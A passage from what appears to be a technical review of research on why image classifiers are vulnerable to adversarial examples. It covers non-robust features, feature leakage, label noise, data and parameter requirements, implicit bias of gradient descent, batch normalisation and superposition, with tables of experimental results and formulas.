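| Original images, adversarial training | Patterns that survive attack | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Robust dataset | Patterns a robust network uses | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Non-robust dataset | Patterns an ordinary network uses | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Relabelled, random targets | Changes made by the attack | 63.3% | Not reported |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | Changes made by the attack | 43.7% | Not reported |

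Guessing would give 10% accuracy. On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets, compared with 96.6% with the original images.

The network trained on the robust dataset resisted some attacks without adversarial training, which suggests that changing the data alone can change robustness. But its robust accuracy fell to 21.85% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, compared with 70.90% for an adversarially trained network. Later tests with stronger attacks found much less robustness, so the relabelled datasets became the more important evidence.

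Ilyas and colleagues strengthened their result with a control in which they built the relabelled sets by attacking an adversarially trained network, which resists small changes. Accuracy dropped to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed-target case, the new network gave the next class in the list for 65.5% of test images, so it had learned from the visible content. The figure was only 16.2% when the source network was an ordinary one. The effect therefore depends on which network was attacked, not only on the wrong labels and altered pixels.

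### Repetitions and related evidence

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. They obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets, almost the same as the original result. With fixed targets they obtained 33.4%, which is ten points below the original but still well above chance, even though the visible content was misleading.

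Medical images show a similar effect. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five datasets, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The new network did much better than chance on all five, reaching 59.24% on the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of brittle patterns, lowered accuracy on these slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. This fits the idea that the patterns are useful, and would explain why robustness tends to reduce accuracy. But adversarial training also changes other things about a network, so discarded patterns may not account for the whole loss.

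Brittle patterns can also mislead a network without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. When fine detail was removed from the images in the 4.3% group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This figure probably overstates the harm done by brittle patterns, because the ordinary network had misclassified every image in the group, so any disturbance could only raise its accuracy. When the fine detail was transplanted onto other images, it transferred its wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. At least some brittle patterns therefore seem to depend on the rest of the image.

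### From relabelled images to "features, not bugs"

The argument from the relabelling experiments to the claim in the paper's title has five steps:

1. The new network classifies unaltered images better than chance, so it must have learned patterns that predict the labels of unaltered images.
2. It learned them from the changes made by the attack, because the visible content was uninformative or misleading.
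3. The patterns belong to the data and are not quirks copied from the attacked network.
4. The attacked network misclassified the altered images because of these patterns.
5. Other adversarial examples work in the same way.

The test results leave little doubt about step 1. The new networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the usual test images. The other steps are less certain.

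### Leakage of robust features

Step 2 is doubtful for random targets. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment on the experiments published in *Distill*, Goh (2019) proposed that the attack might add faint traces of robust features to the images.

An example from the original researchers' reply shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1, so the feature is robust. Assigning labels at random removes its correlation with the label. But the attack then pushes every image labelled "cat" up to 1.1 or −0.9, and every image labelled "dog" down to 0.9 or −1.1. The feature now averages 0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A new network can learn from this difference that high values mean "cat", and it will then classify unaltered images correctly.

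To measure the leakage, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. For at least 80% of test images, this classifier's prediction provably stays the same under any L2 change of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set when the targets were random, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, when they were fixed.

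Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the original result for the ImageNet subset, and the CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. More complex robust features could account for more. The control with a robust source network suggests leakage of a similar size, since a new network trained on its perturbations also reached about 25%.

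Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that leakage occurs with random targets and said they had designed the fixed-target dataset partly to rule it out. In that dataset, robust features strongly indicate the original class, and a small change cannot reverse them. Goh accepted that most of the fixed-target accuracy plausibly comes from non-robust features. The fixed-target experiment is therefore the better evidence, although its accuracy is lower. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage may explain part of their results.

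The fixed-target result also answers the objection about mixtures. If the attack had changed only a useless ingredient, such as the noise value added to the ear shape, the new network would have learned to connect cats' ears with the label "deer" and would have failed on unaltered images.

### Whether the new network merely copies the old one

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network distils the attacked one, meaning that it learns to imitate the attacked network from that network's outputs. He found that networks could partly learn a task from images paired with another network's mistaken labels. On this view, the relabelled images may carry information about the attacked network's general behaviour, and adversarial perturbations are only one way to pass it on.

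Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If the new network is copying features instead, that fits their original proposal. Their reply supports step 3 because the copied features must be predictive. Otherwise, they would be useless on real images.

But it does not explain why small changes can reverse the pattern. The pattern may be faint in the images themselves, like the texture in the cats-and-dogs example, or the way the attacked network stores the pattern may make its response fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) places the cause inside the network, in features that overlap within a layer.

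### Adversarial examples that teach nothing general

Nakkiran showed that steps 4 and 5 do not hold for all adversarial examples. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network $f$ with the help of ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, which had the same architecture but different random initial weights. His attack looks for a small change that lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term rewards the attack when $f$ outputs the target class $t$. The sum rewards it when the other ten networks still output the correct class $y$. If every network used the same pattern in the data to recognise $t$, changing that pattern would increase the sum, so the search should favour changes that affect only $f$.

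He then tested the adversarial examples on a newly trained network not used in the search, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The last two columns of the table show how often a network trained on the relabelled images assigned an unaltered test image to its correct class, and how often to the next class in the list.

| Attack and budget | Fools $f$ | Transfers to a new network | Correct class after relabelled training | Next class after relabelled training |
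|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His adversarial examples nearly always fooled the attacked network but almost never transferred, and a new network trained on the relabelled images learned only their visible content. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this experiment, using adversarial examples built to avoid transfer. Accuracy was 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed targets, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Ordinary PGD gave 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

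Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD call for caution about the original experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues found that their new network followed the attack's changes more often than the visible content. In Nakkiran's L-infinity run, the network followed the visible content more often, with 40.4% of its answers in the next class and 23.7% correct. His L2 run used five times their budget, yet its accuracy was about ten points lower. Networks could learn brittle patterns in every version, but whether they rely on them more than on visible ones appears to depend on the attack and the training set-up.

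Besides removing brittle patterns of the target class, Nakkiran's construction may add brittle patterns of the original class, because the sum in his loss rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in that class. The relabelled images would then pair both visible and brittle cat patterns with the label "deer", and a new network trained on them would fail the ordinary test. This would partly explain the low accuracy. But it does not explain why $f$ outputs the target class for images that nearly every other network classifies correctly. Something peculiar to $f$ must cause this, so these examples are model-specific bugs.

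Nakkiran also made a network vulnerable using data that contain no brittle pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.9 on these images. But when he trained a deep network on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile while memorising the wrong labels. In this setting, overfitting to noisy labels is enough to cause vulnerability, even without useful non-robust features.

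### What the original researchers claimed

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's findings and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. They had already conceded in a footnote to the original paper that vulnerability could arise in other ways. Their main thesis was that fixing bugs will not be enough, because an attacker can exploit useful brittle patterns as long as the dataset contains them and nothing in training discourages a network from using them. This thesis is compatible with both kinds of adversarial example, and is much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

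They also argued that the robust dataset rules out some explanations based on training alone. Ordinary training with the usual optimiser and architecture gave a partly robust network on that dataset, so this setup does not produce the same vulnerability on every dataset. The setup may still determine which of the available patterns a network learns.

The two sides agreed more closely about transfer. If different networks learn the same brittle patterns from similar data, an attack that reverses these patterns should fool them all, while an attack that exploits a flaw in one network should fool only that network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target dataset made from a ResNet-50, a common type of image network. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they hardly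 transferred and networks learned almost nothing from them. Differences in how well architectures learn the same patterns would explain why transfer is common but incomplete. However, five architectures are a small sample, and those that resemble the ResNet-50 might score highly on both measures because they process images in a similar way.

### Other learning objectives

In the original experiments, networks learned from labels and were then tested on predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They compared supervised learning with three other objectives:

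- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise from an image.

They built robust and non-robust datasets by Ilyas and colleagues' method, using networks trained with labels. They then trained a network with each objective on one of these datasets, fitted a linear classifier to its internal activations, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy of the same procedure with the original training images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

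| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Robust features kept most of their usefulness under every learning objective. Non-robust features were useful in training with labels, especially on CIFAR-10, but lost most of their usefulness in training without labels. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels also did not transfer to other objectives. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning objective and not "real" features.

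This conclusion relies on a stricter standard than the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. A faint texture might separate cats from dogs perfectly but hardly help a network fill in the missing half of a photograph. A network trained on this task could fail to encode the texture, and a linear classifier added afterwards could not recover it. The low scores are therefore compatible with brittle patterns that are present in the data and predict the labels. But they are evidence against the stronger idea that these patterns are part of the general structure of images, which any good learner would pick up.

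The transfer results support this narrower view. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. If shared brittle patterns cause transfer, the patterns that networks share depend on the learning objective as well as the images.

### Features derived from a kernel

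Brittle patterns can also be studied without training any particular network. Training an extremely wide network by gradient descent with a squared-error loss is equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, measures this similarity. It depends on the architecture but, in the limit of infinite width, not on the random initial weights.

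If $X$ contains the training inputs and $Y$ their labels, the prediction for a new input $x$ is $\Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y$. The matrix $\Theta(X, X)$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, which split the prediction into a sum:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x, X)\,v_i v_i^{\top} Y$$

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this decomposition to define features and found some that were useful but not robust. According to *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), they observed that the features with the largest eigenvalues are the most robust and that networks usually learn them first. They also found that adversarial training strengthens this tendency. *Robust Feature Inference* proves that features with large eigenvalues are more robust.

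The kernel has no trained weights and no particular random initialisation, so its non-robust features cannot be accidents of one training run. Attacks computed from the kernel also fooled networks of ordinary width, which suggests that real networks use some of the same features. This independently supports step 3 of the argument. But the kernel depends on an architecture as well as the data, so these results do not show that the images alone make the patterns brittle. Real networks also change their kernel during training, and may learn features that the fixed kernel lacks.

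### How many attacks use brittle patterns

The fixed-target experiments show that standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features, that networks can learn them, and that ordinary PGD attacks change them, but not that most adversarial examples depend on them. The 43.7% accuracy after training on relabelled data is not the share of adversarial examples that used brittle patterns. A new network might learn just as much from a dataset in which a minority of the perturbations carried a predictive pattern and the rest exploited flaws specific to the attacked network.

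A single perturbation can also change predictive patterns and exploit flaws peculiar to one network. Nakkiran suggested that the gradient an attacker follows has a component for each, and that PGD moves along both. A new network trained on the resulting examples could then learn from the predictive component even if the other component had caused the original network's error. Researchers have to examine adversarial examples one at a time to find out how often each component causes the error, as Crawford and colleagues did by measuring how each example affects independently trained networks.

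## Data, labels, optimisation and architecture

A brittle pattern makes a network vulnerable only if training leads the network to rely on it. Researchers have therefore looked for causes in training: too few images, wrong labels, limited computation or network size, the solutions the optimiser tends to find, and particular layers. Most of the proofs concern idealised data or networks with one hidden layer, and researchers have directly tested only some of these causes on practical networks.

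### Too few training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that training a robust classifier can require many more examples than training an accurate one. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, so each value typically averages about 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The noise in each value has a standard deviation of up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough for 1% error on unaltered inputs, because the example multiplied by its label can serve as the weights of a linear classifier.

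For an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ and the largest noise allowed, the number of examples $n$ needed for robust accuracy lies in the range

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses.

Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 4.7. A learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses that average as its weights. The attacker may change each value by 0.5.

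| Training examples | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1% | About 99% |
| 5 | Below 0.01% | About 37% |
| 13 | Below 0.01% | About 1% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. This noise largely cancels when the classifier scores an unaltered input, but the attacker chooses the sign of each change to match the weight, so the noise in every weight adds to the attack's effect. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. The classes are far enough apart here for a robust classifier to exist, so the vulnerability comes entirely from the shortage of examples.

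In the proof of the lower limit, the attacker shifts each class by the best estimate of its mean that the training examples allow. After this shift, no learner trained only on those examples can tell the classes apart, so a shortage of data could also explain why some adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Schmidt and colleagues then tested practical networks. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network learned to classify its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. In other experiments, they trained on random subsets of different sizes and kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, which came close to isolating the effect of the number of images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy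 did.

These experiments show that too little data limits what adversarial training can achieve. But a lack of data does not explain why ordinary training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images gives a robust accuracy of about zero, since adversarial training reaches 47% on the same images.

The additional examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and a term for predictions that change when the input does. An algorithm can reduce the second term without labels. They proved that, in a model like Schmidt and colleagues', enough unlabelled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they used this approach to improve robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But more data does not always restore the ordinary accuracy lost through adversarial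 training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can even widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improve with scale. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They repeated this with image generators of different quality. For perfect synthetic images, their formula for the loss is

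$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The fit implies that the best use of additional computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

Using these predictions, they trained the network that leads RobustBench, raising the best robust accuracy from 71.07% to 73.71%. They also reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million parameters. An earlier network with 267 million parameters used the same amount of computation and scored 70.69%. It was too large for the number of images it learned from.

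Robust accuracy levels off near 90% in the formula, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used, though an extrapolation this long is uncertain. The experiments cannot separate the benefit of more images from that of longer training, because each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant more training steps.

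To find out what the remaining 10% might be, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong under attack. The people recognised about 64% of these on average, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the object look to most of the people like one of another class.

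If people had recognised all the attacked images that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. But the attack was designed to fool the network, not people, so this figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy. Three researchers are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

About 28% of the network's counted errors may not come from adversarial examples, because the correct answer has changed or is no longer clear. Without these invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the corresponding human estimate to 96.46%. This correction matters mainly for robust networks, because attacks on them tend to change the image visibly.

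Wu and colleagues reported a slightly higher score in 2025 with a vision transformer. The scaling experiments did not cover that architecture, so the score does not directly test the formula.

### Memorised wrong labels

Networks can fit wrong labels in their training data without becoming noticeably less accurate on new images. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that this memorisation can still make them vulnerable. Suppose the images of a class fall into small clusters, each with radius $\rho$, and the network outputs the given label for every training image. If one image in a cluster has a wrong label, an attacker can cause an error by moving any other image in that cluster to the mislabelled one, a distance of at most $2\rho$.

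A small fraction of wrong labels can affect every cluster. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% of labels wrong, the theorem requires about 76,000 training images for a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. A change of $2\rho$ to any image can then fool any classifier that fits all the labels, whatever its architecture.

They tested the mechanism on a toy dataset of copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with random noise added to each copy. They flipped a share of the labels and trained a small network until it fitted all of them. At one noise level, error on new unaltered images stayed near zero over a range of label-error rates, while error under attack jumped. In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. The network was also harder to attack early in training, before it had fitted the wrong labels.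 Nakkiran had seen a similar change in an experiment with black and white images.

Adversarial training partly prevents this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images (9,000 of 60,000). An ordinary network fitted the whole set, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 images, 994 of them randomly labelled. Adversarial training therefore still fitted most of the random labels. In CIFAR-10, it also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images. The test set contains similar images, so this may explain part of the fall in ordinary accuracy.

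The theorem requires dense clusters that each contain only one class, and real images may not form such clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed this condition, but their guarantee can then require an enormous dataset. They calculated that MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.2 would need about $10^{784}$ images, yet label errors visibly harm networks trained on 50,000. They also proved that no guarantee covering all classifiers can be much better, because some classifiers can fit wrong labels by making errors only in tiny regions around the mislabelled points. The harm seen in practice must therefore depend on how networks fill in the space around a mislabelled image.

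Their most informative test changed only the labels used to train a practical network. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. A network that fitted all these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The same rate of uniformly random errors reduced robustness more. The images that people mislabelled were unusual, so they probably had fewer correctly labelled images nearby for an attacker to exploit. If adding 9% of human errors barely reduces robustness, removing the much rarer errors in the original dataset should not improve it much. Sanyal and colleagues likewise found that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust.

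### Robust learning that takes too much computation

Even if a robust classifier exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it, finding it may take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers this possibility alongside three others: that no robust classifier exists, that learning one requires too much data, and that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

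They first argued that a shortage of data is not the general explanation. If a task has a known list of candidate classifiers and at least one is robust, a learner can test every candidate on the training examples under attack and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues has essentially $2^d$ possible pairs of classes, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. This is consistent with the lower limit of Schmidt and colleagues, which is smaller. But the procedure may have to test all $2^d$ candidates, which is impossible in practice.

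Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which efficient robust learning fails. A simple linear classifier separates the two classes but is easy to fool. A robust classifier must use a few hidden directions in which the classes are far apart. In all other directions the inputs look like Gaussian noise. Even in the hidden directions, many of their averages match those of the noise, so these directions are hard to find from the data.

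The proof covers algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data. These include stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. The number of averages they must query grows exponentially with $d$, even if each answer is extremely precise. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, later built a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption, although a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs.

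Both tasks are artificial, and neither result shows that learning to classify photographs robustly is computationally hard. No experiment can remove a computational limit and measure the change in robust accuracy, so how much this cause contributes is unknown. A computational limit can also look like a shortage of data. In the constructed task, a large network might fit every training example robustly without finding the hidden directions, and would then fail on new examples, much as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do.

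### Networks too small to be smooth

A network can also be too small to fit its training data with a smooth function. This is a limit on what the network can represent, and no amount of computation during training would remove it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered $n$ training examples with $d$ input values and some unavoidable noise in the labels. They proved that if a function with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its steepest slope must be at least about

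$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this would be about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof uses concentration of measure. A smooth function of many inputs is nearly constant over most of the data, so a particular function with slope at most $L$ fits $n$ random labels with probability of only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

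Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues and called the comparison highly speculative. Adversarially trained networks went from about 10% to 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the digits are given an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The later billion-parameter network by Wang and colleagues does not show whether this prediction is right, because the law does not specify how much robust accuracy a network of a given size can reach.

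The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit also depends on the assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) allows any distribution and obtains a minimum slope of only about $\sqrt{n/p}$, so about $n$ parameters might be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the original law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including those common in classification.

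At most, this law makes a large network necessary for a smooth fit, not sufficient. Ordinary networks with hundreds of millions of parameters still have almost no robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that network size is not always the main limit on robustness, since their smaller network did better by training on more images.

### Solutions that gradient descent prefers

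When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the optimiser determines which one the network ends up with. Its tendency to reach some settings rather than others is called implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to a vulnerable network even when a robust one exists.

They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $f_\theta$ be the network and let the labels $y_i$ be 1 or −1. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, earlier theorems show that further training moves the direction of its weights towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions of this problem:

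$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

For a linear classifier without an offset, smaller weights mean a boundary farther from the data, but this is no longer true with a hidden layer.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples in 3,072 dimensions, half in each class, all at right angles to one another and of length $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A robust network can use one neuron per example, with a threshold that keeps the neuron off for all the others. Flipping any prediction then takes an L2 change of more than 13.9. Another network uses only two neurons, each adding up the examples of one class. It also classifies every example correctly, but a change of 1.75 can fool it. If the weights are balanced between layers, the measure of weight size being minimised is about 1,000 for the robust network and 0.8 for the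 other. Minimising it therefore favours shared neurons, which let an attacker push against all the examples in the sum at once.

Vardi and colleagues proved that, for nearly orthogonal examples, every solution that meets the conditions is vulnerable in this way, however wide the network. Up to a constant factor, a change of length $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, is enough to flip the network's prediction on every training example when it is added to one class and subtracted from the other. The same change works on every network that gradient flow could reach, because it depends only on the training data. In 3,072 dimensions, the theorem covers at most 1,024 training examples if they are exactly orthogonal, and only roughly $\sqrt{d}$ if they are random. In their experiments, the same kind of change still fooled small networks on almost every training example when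 there were far more examples than dimensions.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test examples and large datasets. The data form clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal. Gradient flow leads to a network that is accurate on new examples but easy to fool, although another network of the same kind would tolerate changes comparable to the distance between clusters. Making the network wider does not help, so having enough parameters for a smooth function does not guarantee that training will find one.

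These proofs describe what happens after unlimited training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite time, starting from small weights. They proved that each hidden neuron comes to represent an average of the cluster centres. As a result, with $k$ clusters, the change needed to fool the network is about $\sqrt{k}$ times smaller than for the most robust possible network. They also proved that the network becomes as robust as possible if it is trained to identify the individual cluster instead of only the class.

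Finer labels help on real images too. CIFAR-100 has 100 detailed classes grouped into 20 broad ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the broad labels and another on the detailed labels, and added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The second network made fewer errors under attack at every budget they tried. This supports the averaging account, but detailed labels also give the network more information about each image, which could explain the improvement whether or not it prevents averaging.

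### Which patterns a network learns first

Unlike the cluster models, the model in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) includes brittle patterns like those in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Each image consists of many patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and the rest contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a texture mixed with noise. Some networks fit the data perfectly using only the robust features, and others do so using only the non-robust ones.

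Li and Li proved that ordinary training of a small convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features. The activation function in their network is cubic near zero, so at the start of training a feature's growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. They assume that this sum is much larger for the non-robust feature. If the robust feature is five times as strong, the non-robust patches must outnumber the robust ones by far more than 125 to 1. The theorem therefore shows how a network can mainly learn weak but widespread patterns, but this result follows largely from its assumptions.

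Adversarial training reverses the outcome in this model. The attack cancels the weak features during training, so the network gains more from strengthening the robust ones. Li and Li also observed this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But adversarial training changes the images, loss and weights together, so its success does not show that the order in which features grow is the main cause of vulnerability in practical networks.

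Allen-Zhu and Li gave a related explanation in 2020, in *Feature Purification*. In their model, each input combines a few patterns from a larger set. Ordinary training leaves small amounts of many unrelated patterns in each neuron's weights, and adversarial training removes them. These impurities make the network vulnerable even when the patterns themselves are robust. In Li and Li's model, by contrast, the network learns a brittle pattern.

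### Particular layers

Researchers have blamed batch normalisation for adversarial vulnerability more directly than any other layer. It rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images, which usually makes deep networks easier to train. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without it on five datasets and found that it reduced accuracy under small attacks and random noise by double-digit percentages. Replacing it with a penalty on large weights removed the link between vulnerability and the number of input dimensions.

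Later researchers disagreed about the reason. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, blamed the fixed averages that batch normalization uses after training, which no longer fit the activations when an attacker changes the image. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argued instead that batch normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features. Removing the layer is an intervention on practical networks, but it also changes training speed and the size of the weights and gradients, any of which could affect robustness.

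Schmidt and colleagues made a narrower change to MNIST networks by replacing the first convolutional layer with a fixed one that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\epsilon))$ for each pixel $x$. Most pixels in a digit image are black. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, both outputs stay at zero, so the change doesn't reach the rest of the network. With this layer, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time for a perturbation budget of 0.1, and adversarial training needed far fewer images. The original network could have learned the same operation, so the new layer added no capacity. On CIFAR-10, where most pixel values lie between the extremes, the layer made no noticeable difference.

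## Superposition and interference between represented features

Allen-Zhu and Li described a mixing of unrelated patterns in neural networks, and the superposition hypothesis offers a reason this mixing might persist no matter how well a network is trained. If a network represents more properties of its inputs than a layer has dimensions, it must store them along overlapping directions. Activating one property then slightly affects others, and an attacker can combine these small effects.

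### How overlapping features interfere

A represented feature, unlike a data feature, is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge. Suppose feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that the layer's activations are approximately the sum

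$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A later neuron can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

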